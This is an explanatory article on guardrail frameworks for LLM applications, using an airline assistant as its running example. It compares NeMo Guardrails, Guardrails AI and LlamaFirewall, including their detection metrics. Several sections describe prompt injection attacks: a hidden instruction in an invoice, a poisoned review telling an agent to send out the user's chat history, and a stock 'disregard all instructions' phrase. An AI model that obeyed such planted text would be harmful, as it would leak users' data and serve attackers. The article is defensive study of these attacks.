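# Programmable guardrail frameworks for LLM applications: NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and LlamaFirewall

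## What does a guardrail framework do?

A guardrail framework is a software toolkit that developers use to check what goes into and comes out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without changing the model itself. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. A bank might use one guardrail to remove account numbers from a chatbot's answers and another to keep the chatbot from discussing politics. The framework lets developers write these checks, put them in order and run them while customers are using the application.

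NVIDIA published the open-source framework NeMo Guardrails in 2023, mainly to keep conversations on a course the developer has set. Guardrails AI, a Python library from the company of the same name, also dates from 2023. The company's *What is Guardrails?* lists two functions for the library: checking inputs and outputs, and getting structured data out of a model. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 for LLMs that act on their own, by editing code or reading web pages. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes the framework as a final layer of defense against the security risks of such systems.

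When a message arrives, a guardrail framework passes it to a check, gets a verdict back and acts on it. Whether the verdict is right depends on the check, so two teams can run the same framework and end up with very different protection. The check often comes from outside the framework. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Guardrails, for example, list support for Nemotron Safety Guard, a separate safety model. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes LlamaFirewall as a policy engine that "orchestrates multiple security scanners", though Meta also ships it with detectors of its own. Dong and colleagues complained in 2024 that NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI "only provide the basic infrastructure", with no thorough study of how to build a satisfactory guardrail from it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati,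 2026) adds that the strength of the whole depends on each check, and that many checks are themselves trained models that make mistakes.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a passenger tells an airline's support assistant that the airline has cancelled Friday's flight, asks for a refund, and pastes in a card number to help. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* describes five stages at which NeMo Guardrails can intervene, and these stages can also be used to describe the other frameworks.

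A check at the input stage can let the message through, reject it or alter it, for instance by masking the card number before the model receives it. The application then looks up the airline's refund policy and adds the relevant paragraphs to the model's prompt. A check at this retrieval stage can drop a paragraph that comes from an untrusted source.

If the developer has written dialogue rules, they then determine how the assistant handles a refund request. In NeMo Guardrails, developers write these rules in a language named Colang. A rule might require the assistant to get a booking reference first. Once it has the reference, the model calls a tool (ordinary software, such as the booking system) to confirm the cancellation and start the refund. Checks can compare the refund with the fare before the call and inspect the booking system's reply afterwards. The model then drafts an answer.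 An output check can compare the draft with the policy text, remove another passenger's name or withhold the answer.

Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, and many applications use no others. Checking the stages in between matters more once a model can spend money.

### Rules inside the model and rules around it

LLM makers train their models to decline dangerous requests, typically by collecting people's ratings of many answers and adjusting the model toward the ones they preferred. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, calls the resulting restrictions embedded rails because they are inside the model. The paper proposes programmable rails, which are rules that a developer writes and that a separate program enforces at run time as a proxy between the user and the model.

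The airline has good reasons to want programmable rails. No model maker will train in a rule that refunds above 500 euros go to a human, because that rule is specific to the airline. When the limit drops to 400, someone edits a file, whereas changing an embedded rail requires more training and, according to Rebedea and colleagues, a large set of human-rated answers for each rail. An airline that rents a closed model over the internet may be unable to retrain it at all. Programmable rails don't depend on the underlying model, so the airline can keep them when it changes supplier. People can also read them, which helps when a passenger complains and someone has to work out why the assistant refused.

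A simpler alternative, which often works, is to write the rule into the instructions that accompany every message to the model. But a prompt can't enforce a behaviour, as Ramnauth and colleagues point out, and small changes in wording can change the result. A check in plain code works whether or not the model follows its instructions. However, much of the first NeMo Guardrails consisted of prompts to an LLM, so it must have shared some of this weakness. Rebedea and colleagues called the approach imperfect and advised developers to combine it with embedded rails wherever possible, especially for safety.

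### Patterns, classifiers and judges

How the airline should build a given check depends mostly on how much context the check must process and how long the passenger can wait.

A fixed rule is ordinary code, very often a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. For example, a rule can find likely card numbers almost instantly by looking for sixteen digits in groups of four, and anyone can inspect why it matched. However, it doesn't take the meaning of the text into account. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions, tested a list of keywords and patterns as a baseline. The list caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set but flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless prompts that touched on security.

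A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be, for example, an attack or an insult, often on a scale such as 0 to 1. The developer sets the threshold at which a text is flagged. According to *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), classifiers generalise better than patterns to new attacks. The Prompt Guard 2 classifier in LlamaFirewall can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments. Vocabulary can also mislead a classifier. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested one on legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether a certain kind of online post is a crime. It flagged 85 of 238 before Chen trained it further on such cases.

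An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with a question about the text it is checking. Rebedea and colleagues' output check gave an LLM the draft answer and the question, "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" A judge can work from a whole policy in plain language, which the developer can rewrite without retraining anything. The model then has to work out which clauses apply, which *LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrails of this type, treats as the central difficulty. Judges can also give reasons for their verdicts. They are slower than small classifiers because an LLM produces its verdict one token at a time, as *Opir* (2026), a paper on a rival family of such classifiers, stresses. Chen puts LLM-based guard models at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds per check and small single-pass classifiers at 35 to 50. These figures are rough and depend on hardware;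 even an old-fashioned word-counting classifier in the same study took 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

A developer can combine them. Chen's system runs a small classifier on every message and consults a larger model only when the classifier is unsure. In a live run of 130 queries, the classifier settled 123. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions, argues for splitting the work by type of threat, with rules handling the threats they can decide and a more expensive judge handling only those that rules cannot decide even in principle.

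### Jailbreaks, agents and injections

Some guardrails protect against accidents, such as a model inventing a refund policy. Others protect against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are user messages written to make a model ignore its safety training. For example, if a model's training discourages insults, a passenger might ask it to play a pirate with a grudge against pilots, hoping it will insult pilots in character.

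An agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by calling tools over several steps. The airline's assistant is an agent because it looks up bookings and starts refunds. Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material such as a web page or email to redirect the agent that reads it. Suppose the passenger also claims for a hotel night and attaches the invoice. The invoice contains an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, for any AI system processing the document to recommend the hotel's spa.

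The passenger's message is harmless, so checking it finds nothing. The guardrail has to check either the invoice or what the agent does next. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) explain that monitoring actions is useful because a hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's instructions only by calling tools, and those calls leave a log that a detector can search for signs of hijacking.

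### Measuring a guardrail

The usual measure of security for an application with its guardrails switched on is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues point out that a jailbreak counts as a success only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training, so a low rate may be due as much to the model as to the guardrail. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes with the guardrail in place. The latency a guardrail adds is the average response time with it minus the average without it. Part of this delay is a design choice, because an application can show its answer while the checks are still running (streaming) or hold it until they finish (blocking). In *Examples*, OpenAI labels streaming "fast" and blocking "slow" for its own guardrails library. With streaming, the user may have read part of a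 bad answer before a check stops it.

For a single detector, recall is the share of attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

These measures can make the same detector look very different. Suppose the airline receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

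| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%. In general, if *a* is the share of attacks in the traffic, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, precision is *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*f*). When *a* is tiny, most alarms come from harmless messages unless *f* is also tiny. Better recall hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%.

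Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting intruders' commands on company computers, gives an example from the security researcher Axelsson: if a disease affects one person in 10,000 and its test has a 1% false-positive rate, almost everyone who tests positive is healthy.

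Published scores tend to hide the problem because test sets contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic probably does. The airline's detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set that is half attacks, but its F1 score on the airline's traffic is 0.15. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. Shire and Kim calculated that a detector they had trained, which had an F1 score above 0.98 on their main test, would have a precision of 0.070 at 999 harmless inputs per attack. The least certain part of all such calculations is the true share of attacks in live traffic. Abbasi and colleagues call it "small and unknown", and it is hard to be more specific without a particular application's logs.

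The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends tolerating extra alarms to avoid missing an intruder, because human analysts can sift through them. When a guardrail blocks messages automatically, no analyst reviews the alarm, and the passenger gets no help. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, says providers are unlikely to want a detector that wrongly blocks even 3% of harmless use.

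Errors accumulate in agents because a check may run on every tool result. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with twenty harmless tool results has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The rate per task is therefore useful alongside the rate per message, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, reports both for one of its test sets.

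## How do NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI control a chatbot?

NeMo Guardrails classifies a user's message and then looks up what the chatbot should do next. Guardrails AI runs checks on one text at a time and, if a check fails, can repair the text, withhold it or have the model write another.

### A political question in NeMo Guardrails

Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant whom it would vote for, and the airline wants the assistant to stay out of politics. A developer could write this in Colang:

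```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party should I vote for?"
  "What do you think of the president?"

define flow
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

The phrase "ask about politics" is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means, and the two questions are examples of it. The second block is a flow, which sets the order of messages and other events. Longer flows can branch or call other software.

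The passenger will probably use different words from the examples, so NeMo Guardrails first has an LLM translate the message into a canonical form. The toolkit searches a database for the stored examples closest in meaning to the message and puts them into a prompt (up to five in a sample prompt from Rebedea and colleagues), along with the conversation so far. The LLM continues the pattern and writes "ask about politics". It can also create a form that the developer never defined, such as "ask about airport strike", whereas older chatbot software sorted messages into a closed list of intents.

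The toolkit then looks for a flow that matches the form. Here it finds the one above, whose next step is "bot inform cannot answer". If no flow matches, the LLM proposes a next step modelled on existing flows. For example, if a travel assistant has a flow for booking bus tickets and a user wants a flight, the LLM should generate a similar flow for flights.

Finally, an LLM writes the reply from a prompt that includes the chosen step. The reply might say that the chatbot can help with flights but not with elections. NVIDIA explains in the project's repository that the developer can also supply a fixed reply, whose wording the model cannot influence.

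Only the lookup in the middle is a fixed rule, and it works only if the LLM translates the message into the right canonical form. If the LLM labels the passenger's question "make small talk", the politics flow never starts.

In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues measured how accurately models, now obsolete, translated user messages into canonical forms. They used bank customers' questions covering 77 intents, turned each intent into a canonical form, and tested 231 messages. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right form 77% of the time when the database held all the available examples, 65% with three examples per intent, and 50% with one. It chose the right next step somewhat more often (83% with all the examples), so a wrong label didn't always lead to a wrong response. Still, a developer who writes only one example per topic will get a much weaker guardrail than they might expect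 from reading the Colang file.

The newer gpt-3.5-turbo did worse, at 38%, because it phrased its canonical forms in more varied ways. Its score rose to 73% once the test also accepted forms that were similar in meaning. But the developer then has to decide how similar a form must be to count as a match.

### Execution rails

A flow can also run a check written in Python, which Rebedea and colleagues call an execution rail. They supplied several for safety, all of which worked by asking an LLM a yes-or-no question.

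Input moderation checks whether a user's message would make a language model break its moderation policies. Output moderation checks whether the draft answer is acceptable. If the message or the draft fails its check, a flow can delete the draft and send a standard notice instead.

The fact-checking rail needs a source text that the application has already looked up, such as the airline's refund policy. It gives the LLM the source and the draft and prompts it to judge whether the source entails the draft, meaning the draft follows from the source alone. A draft that promises a refund within three days fails if the policy mentions no deadline, even if the airline usually pays that fast.

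When there is no source to check an answer against, the hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times. It then gives an LLM all but one of the answers as context and asks whether the remaining answer agrees with them. Invented details tend to vary more between answers than facts the model has learned, but a mistake the model repeats every time will pass the check. In the sample flow, a failed check leaves the answer in place and adds a warning that it may be wrong.

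Rebedea and colleagues tested moderation with 200 prompts. Half came from a dataset of attempts to elicit harmful answers, and half were ordinary requests for help.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| with input rail | 87% | 3% |
| with input and output rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| with input and output rails | about 99% | 2% |

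The rails helped text-davinci-003 block many more harmful prompts, since it refused few by itself. With gpt-3.5-turbo, which already refused most of them, the rails blocked about six more out of 100. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had written them with these rails in mind. Blocking 5% of helpful prompts is also a serious drawback, because at that rate the airline would turn away about 5,000 of its 99,900 harmless messages.

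The other checks had smaller or rougher tests. For fact-checking, two models judged whether answers followed from a passage, and each was right about 80% of the time on a set where half the answers were unsupported. For the hallucination rail, Rebedea and colleagues wrote 20 questions with false premises, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 alone did not reject these questions. The rail caught 14 of them (70%), which is too few to draw many conclusions about ordinary mistakes.

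Rebedea and colleagues say the three-step dialogue process costs about three times as much as a plain call to the model and takes about three times as long. The calls depend on one another, so the toolkit can't send them all at once. Moderation adds more calls, and the hallucination rail adds several because it collects extra answers to compare.

### NeMo Guardrails since 2023

NVIDIA has since rewritten Colang as version 2.0, "a complete overhaul" according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.9.0*, a copy of the company's release notes. The new version can run several flows in parallel and match patterns in a stream of events, and NVIDIA intended it for uses such as agents that carry out business processes. But NVIDIA still listed Colang 1.0 as the default when version 0.21 of the toolkit was the latest release.

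The checks have changed more than the dialogue rules. Rebedea and colleagues had hoped to supplement prompting with customised models, and the toolkit now supports NVIDIA models trained for content safety and for keeping to a topic, alongside the older prompted checks. In version 0.21, NVIDIA added an optional engine that runs these models in parallel. In the next version, according to Gitpedia's copy of the release notes, the engine could start writing an answer while the input checks were still running. This hides the delay from the checks, but the work on the answer is wasted if a check blocks the message.

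NeMo Guardrails 0.21 can also check messages from an application without generating a reply. This suits an agent that calls a model itself and needs the toolkit only for the checks.

Some later fixes change what happens when a check itself fails. In the output moderation code that Rebedea and colleagues published, the rail blocked an answer only if the judge model's reply contained "no", so a garbled reply counted as approval. According to NVIDIA's more recent release notes, the new engine reports a safety model's unreadable verdict as an error instead of treating it as a pass. Output checks on streamed answers now block the answer by default if they fail to run.

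### Guardrails AI and the text as data

Guardrails AI grew out of the difficulty of building software on LLMs, which, unlike databases, may not return the same correct answer each time they receive the same query. *Trust, but Verify* (Rajpal, 2023), a conference talk by the company's co-founder, proposed checking each output before anything else uses it. If the output breaks a rule, the application can send both the output and the rule back to the model and have it try again.

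In the library's first form, developers wrote the rules in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), a dialect of XML, which marks up data with tags much as HTML marks up a web page. The airline might want a refund request as two fields:

```
<output>
  <string name="reason" format="length: 20 200"
          on-fail-length="reask" />
  <integer name="euros" format="min-val: 0"
           on-fail-min-val="exception" />
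</output>
```

Each field has a name, a type, a requirement and an action to take if the requirement isn't met. Here the reason must be 20 to 200 characters long, and the library prompts the model again if it isn't. A negative refund raises an error.

The developer uses this specification to create a Guard, an object that wraps the call to the model. The Guard adds to the prompt a description of the fields and an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard text format for data with named fields. When the answer arrives, the Guard checks every field and carries out the chosen actions.

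If a RAIL file contains a type or requirement that the library doesn't support, the library by default treats the field as plain text and skips the quality checks, according to Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*. A developer could easily miss this, because the library raises an error only if a strict setting is turned on.

Developers can now describe the fields in ordinary Python, using the Pydantic library. Many models can return structured data through function calling, a feature designed for passing arguments to tools. The Guard uses function calling where it is available. For other models, the Guard puts the description of the fields in the prompt, according to Guardrails AI's *In-Application*.

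Guardrails AI calls its individual checks validators. A validator receives a value and returns either a pass or a failure with an error message and sometimes a corrected value. Developers can write their own validators or use ready-made ones from the Guardrails Hub, a catalogue that Guardrails AI (2024) launched in February of that year. The Hub later listed 65, from lists of banned words to trained models that look for bias. One Guard can run several validators. In an example from Guardrails AI, a check for competitors' names lets "An apple a day keeps a doctor away" through but flags a sentence about Apple releasing an iPhone.

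### When a validator fails

The developer chooses what happens when each validator fails. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the options with a check for swearing and a model that has written "damn you!"

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| `noop` | The application receives "damn you!" and the library logs the failure |
| `exception` | The library raises an error, and the developer's code decides what to do |
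| `fix` | The application receives "you!" |
| `filter` | The library drops the failing field and keeps any others |
| `refrain` | The library returns nothing at all |
| `reask` | The library sends the error message to the model and asks for another answer |
| `fix_reask` | The library tries the fix, checks the result and asks again only if it still fails |

The default action when a check fails is `noop`, which records the failure but leaves the text unchanged. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* shows a validator for personal information correctly flagging a message that contains a name and an email address, yet the message comes out unchanged. This is useful in a trial run, when a developer wants to know how often a check would fire, but a developer who installs the validator and forgets to choose another action won't block anything.

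The project's introductory example checks that a phone number has three digits, three more, then four, with optional brackets, hyphens and spaces. The number 123-456-7890 passes, but 1234-789-0000 fails because its first group has four digits. Since the developer chose `exception`, the program then receives an error with the message that the result must match the pattern. The validator checks only the format, so 000-000-0000 would also pass.

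Suppose an LLM had extracted the bad number from a passenger's email and the developer had chosen `reask`. The library would put the error message into a new prompt, call the model again and run the validator on the new answer. It would repeat this up to a limit the developer sets. `reask` needs the original messages and access to a model, so it can't work on a bare string like the one in the earlier example.

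If the model miscopied a correct number from the email, the second attempt may well succeed. But if the passenger mistyped the number, the model doesn't have the right one. It might drop a digit and return 123-789-0000, which passes validation and could belong to a stranger. It is then better to raise an error and ask the passenger.

A Guardrails AI demonstration unintentionally shows the same problem. The model's task is to make up a person and an email address, but the validator flags the output for containing personal information. After one re-ask, the model returns placeholders instead of a name and email address, so the output passes the check but is useless for the task.

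Re-asking works better when the prompt contains the information needed to correct the answer. In a talk, Rajpal describes a help-centre chatbot that invents the location of a password setting. The library sends the model its faulty answer, the relevant help article and an explanation of which part the article doesn't support. In this example, the revised answer passes.

Each re-ask requires at least one more model call, so a single retry roughly doubles the price and wait for that answer. The average cost can still be low. If 5% of answers fail and the library retries each once, the application makes an average of 1.05 calls per answer, not counting any models the validators use. NeMo Guardrails' three-step process tripled the cost of every reply when measured in 2023.

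Guardrails AI's developers have become cautious about automatic repair. *Error and Remediation* recommends `reask` and `fix` for simple uses and exceptions for complex ones, because exceptions let the application respond differently to different failures. Only `noop` and `exception` work when the application streams its answer.

### The state of the Guardrails AI project

In 2026, Guardrails AI moved validators from its private registry to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, according to its *Migrating to 0.11.0*. The company also set August 2026 as the end date for the servers where it ran some validators' machine-learning models. Developers who relied on those servers now have to run the models themselves. Existing RAIL files that refer to validators by their registered names should keep working.

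Harvey (2026), a company that makes AI for lawyers, announced in September that it had bought Guardrails AI and that the team would immediately start working on Harvey's products. In the announcement, Harvey reported more than 250,000 downloads of the framework a month but didn't say who will maintain it. The code is still available, but a developer choosing the library today should probably plan for slower fixes.

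Slow fixes would matter because guardrail libraries need security updates like any other software. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the library, 0.10.1, on PyPI, according to *CVE-2026-45758* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Anyone who installed that version that day may have been affected.

### Managing a conversation or validating data

Both toolkits can check inputs and outputs, but NeMo Guardrails also tracks where the conversation stands. NVIDIA describes it as the only guardrail toolkit the company knows of that also models the dialogue between user and LLM. NVIDIA groups Guardrails AI with tools for parsing output.

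In the political example, a Guardrails AI validator could flag the passenger's question or the model's answer as being about politics, but it has no built-in way to determine what should come next in the conversation. It also couldn't check whether the passenger had given a booking reference three messages earlier unless the developer passed that information in. A NeMo Guardrails flow can handle such sequences, so it is better suited to procedures like identifying a customer before discussing an account.

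Guardrails AI is better suited to output that another program will use. A flow can make sure that the assistant asks for a refund amount, but the booking system needs that amount as a number in the right field. A validator can check this exactly, without relying on an LLM to label the conversation correctly. The validator is also easier to test, because a developer can run it on many strings without simulating conversations.

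Developers can use the two frameworks together. NVIDIA added a guide and an example for integrating Guardrails AI in version 0.16 of NeMo Guardrails (NewReleases, *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.16.0*). The airline could use a flow to require a booking reference before any refund, and validators to check that the reference has the right format and that the refund amount is positive and no larger than the fare.

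## How does LlamaFirewall protect an agent?

LlamaFirewall runs checks, which Meta calls scanners, on the text an agent reads, the steps it takes and the code it writes. Two of its three main scanners, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, look for signs that someone is trying to redirect the agent. The third, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in the code the agent writes, whether or not anyone has attacked the agent.

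### Why Meta wanted more than moderation

Chatbot guardrails mostly check for abusive or false text, which makes sense when the worst a system can do is give a bad answer. An agent can also send an email or change the code behind a live website, and it may do so because of text on a page that a stranger wrote. That text can cause damage without being offensive, as with a polite request to forward a customer's booking to a certain address.

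Chennabasappa, a security engineer at Meta, and colleagues designed LlamaFirewall for such cases. Chennabasappa told the news site Help Net Security that the industry had so far focused on moderating content, and criticised safety rules that companies build into their own model services as impossible for outsiders to inspect or adapt.

Chennabasappa and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a "final layer of defense", which implies that other defenses, such as the model's own training, come first. They argue that agents need a run-time monitor because the stakes are high and no deterministic solution exists, meaning one that works every time without depending on a model's judgment. LlamaFirewall isn't deterministic either, since two of its main scanners are language models.

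### Attaching scanners to messages

LlamaFirewall sorts an agent's messages by role. User messages come from the person, assistant messages from the agent, and tool messages from software the agent has called, such as a web browser. The developer lists the scanners to run for each role. For a travel agent that sometimes writes code, the list might be:

```
LlamaFirewall(scanners={
    Role.USER: [ScannerType.PROMPT_GUARD],
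    Role.TOOL: [ScannerType.PROMPT_GUARD],
    Role.ASSISTANT: [ScannerType.AGENT_ALIGNMENT,
                     ScannerType.CODE_SHIELD],
})
```

Each scan returns a decision to allow or block, with a reason and a score. In an example from Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the scan allows a question about the weather in New York with a score of 0 and blocks a demand to disregard all instructions with a score of 0.95. The application has to act on the decision, for example by dropping the message or stopping the agent.

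That introductory example attaches PromptGuard 2 only to user messages. Copying it for an agent that browses the web would leave every web page unchecked, because the pages arrive as tool messages.

### PromptGuard 2

PromptGuard 2 is a small trained classifier that labels a text benign or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override instructions the model has already received, even if the request is harmless or unlikely to work. The first PromptGuard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found this too broad to be useful and dropped it. The narrower definition should reduce false alarms, but PromptGuard 2 can miss an injection that doesn't openly challenge earlier instructions.

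The classifier comes in two sizes. Meta compared them on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from datasets it had not used for training.

| | 86 million parameters | 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Time to check 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |
| Multilingual AUC | 0.995 | 0.942 |

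AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. The smaller model does worse across languages because Meta built it on a model without multilingual training.

The original PromptGuard caught only 21.2% of the English attacks at the same false-positive rate, although its English AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.998 for the larger new model. A classifier can rank most texts correctly and still give a few harmless ones very high scores, which forces the developer to set a threshold that most attacks don't reach. Meta credits the improvement to a training change that penalised the model for overconfidence about harmless examples.

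The 97.5% figure is for direct jailbreaks and doesn't measure how well the model finds instructions hidden in web pages. False alarms also add up across the segments of a long page and across an agent's tool results. If the false alarm rate is 1% per segment, a harmless page of 5,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Meta recommends training the classifier further on an application's own data, and warns that attackers may develop attacks specifically to get past it.

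### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is an LLM judge that compares what an agent is doing with what the user asked for. It can use the agent's messages, tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The judge's prompt includes a few worked examples. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* explains that looking at the whole record helps detect injections that appear harmless in isolation.

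In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to add items to a shopping cart and check out, but the agent tries to list the apartments saved in the user's favourites. AlignmentCheck flags this action because it is unrelated to the shopping, even though listing apartments is not suspicious in itself. The scanner doesn't need to find the injection that caused the change, and it could also catch an agent that strayed from its task without an injection.

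Attacks are harder for AlignmentCheck to notice when their goals resemble the user's. If a hidden instruction makes a travel agent recommend one particular hotel, the recommendation looks like part of planning a trip. AlignmentCheck also has less evidence when the maker of the agent's model keeps the chain of thought private. Meta lists AlignmentCheck as compatible with such closed models, but it would have to rely on the agent's visible messages and actions.

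Meta tested AlignmentCheck on its own private data, with its large model Llama 4 Maverick as the judge. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, as in the airline example, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. Meta calls the scanner "still experimental".

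When Chennabasappa and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on smaller, cheaper Llama models (8 billion parameters or fewer), it raised many more false alarms and the agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks. In Meta's setup instructions, developers connect AlignmentCheck to Together, a company that runs open models for its customers. This would send the record of the agent's work, including any private details, to an outside company.

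To prevent harm, the developer has to run AlignmentCheck before each tool call. Meta's sample code instead scans a finished conversation in which the agent has already booked a flight. A scan at that point is useful for reviewing logs.

### A poisoned travel review

Chennabasappa and colleagues explain how LlamaFirewall's scanners work together using an attack like this one. A user asks a travel-planning agent to plan a week in Lisbon. The agent opens a review site where someone has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server.

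The review arrives as a tool message, and PromptGuard 2 scans it before the agent reads it. If the hidden text explicitly tells the agent to abandon its instructions, PromptGuard 2 should flag it. The application then drops that one hotel review, and the agent continues with other sources.

If the wording is new and PromptGuard 2 misses it, the agent may start to follow the instruction. Its reasoning now mentions collecting old messages, and its next tool call would send them to an unknown address. Neither step helps to plan a trip, so AlignmentCheck should tell the application to stop the agent before the call goes out. The malicious text is already in the agent's context by then, so the application probably has to restart the task without it.

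CodeShield only checks code that the agent writes, and a short program that uploads the chat history might contain none of the security flaws it looks for. A custom scanner could search outgoing messages for card numbers, but it wouldn't flag a summary of someone's holiday plans as private. If PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck both miss the attack, LlamaFirewall probably won't prevent the leak.

### CodeShield

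CodeShield uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. Meta's *CodeShield* lists support for eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. Some of the rules are regular expressions, and others use Semgrep, a tool that analyzes the code's structure and so can distinguish a command from a comment that mentions it.

Meta released CodeShield with its Llama 3 models, before LlamaFirewall existed. The scanner is meant to catch ordinary mistakes as well as the results of attacks. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent for a function that finds users by email address. The agent copies an example from the web that builds the database query by joining strings:

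```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"
```

Here `domain` is whatever a visitor to the website has typed. The program pastes it straight into the query, so a visitor can type database commands instead of a domain, and the database may run them. This weakness, called SQL injection, can expose or destroy other people's records. A parameterised query fixes it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

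In this scenario, also from Chennabasappa and colleagues, CodeShield recognises the joined strings and rejects the code. The agent then has to revise the code until it passes, much as a model does under Guardrails AI's `reask`.

The CodeShield scanner gives reasons that an agent or a programmer can use. In Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial*, it blocks a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and names the line at fault. It reports three unsafe function calls, all for that line, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how bad the code is.

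CodeShield works in two stages to save time. A quick scan takes less than 100 milliseconds, and only code that it flags goes on to a more thorough analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own systems, the first stage resolved about 90% of cases. However, the second stage can't catch problems that the quick scan misses.

Daniel Vaughan's developer guide *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on a labelled set of code written by LLMs, so it missed about one insecure sample in five. General rules like CodeShield's also can't catch some flaws. If a program lets one customer cancel another's booking, each line may look fine, and the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows which bookings each customer should be allowed to cancel.

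### Custom scanners

Developers can add their own scanners by writing a regular expression or an LLM prompt. For example, a regular expression could catch an internal project code that must not leave the company, and a prompt could keep the agent from giving medical advice.

LlamaFirewall's pattern scanner comes with default rules, and Meta's *Prompt Regex Scanner Tutorial* shows it blocking a stock injection phrase, a card number, an email address, a phone number and a US social security number. These defaults are too strict for many applications. A travel agent that applied them to user messages would block anyone who gave a phone number for their hotel booking.

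### Meta's tests on AgentDojo

Meta tested its defenses against injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks with tools such as email. The benchmark plants malicious instructions in the material that the tools return. It then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Meta ran the tests with ten different LLMs as agents. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL*, a summary of the results, gives these attack success rates:

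| Scanners in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

Together the scanners stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with AlignmentCheck accounting for most of the reduction. The attack success rate with both scanners was higher than the roughly 1.2% expected if their misses were unrelated, so attacks that got past one were somewhat more likely to get past the other.

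With both scanners on, utility was 42.7%, which Learnopoly calls a modest drop. Most of the failures must therefore have occurred even without LlamaFirewall. PromptGuard 2 alone reduced utility very little and is much cheaper to run than the other scanner, so it is the easier of the two to justify where a successful attack would do limited damage.

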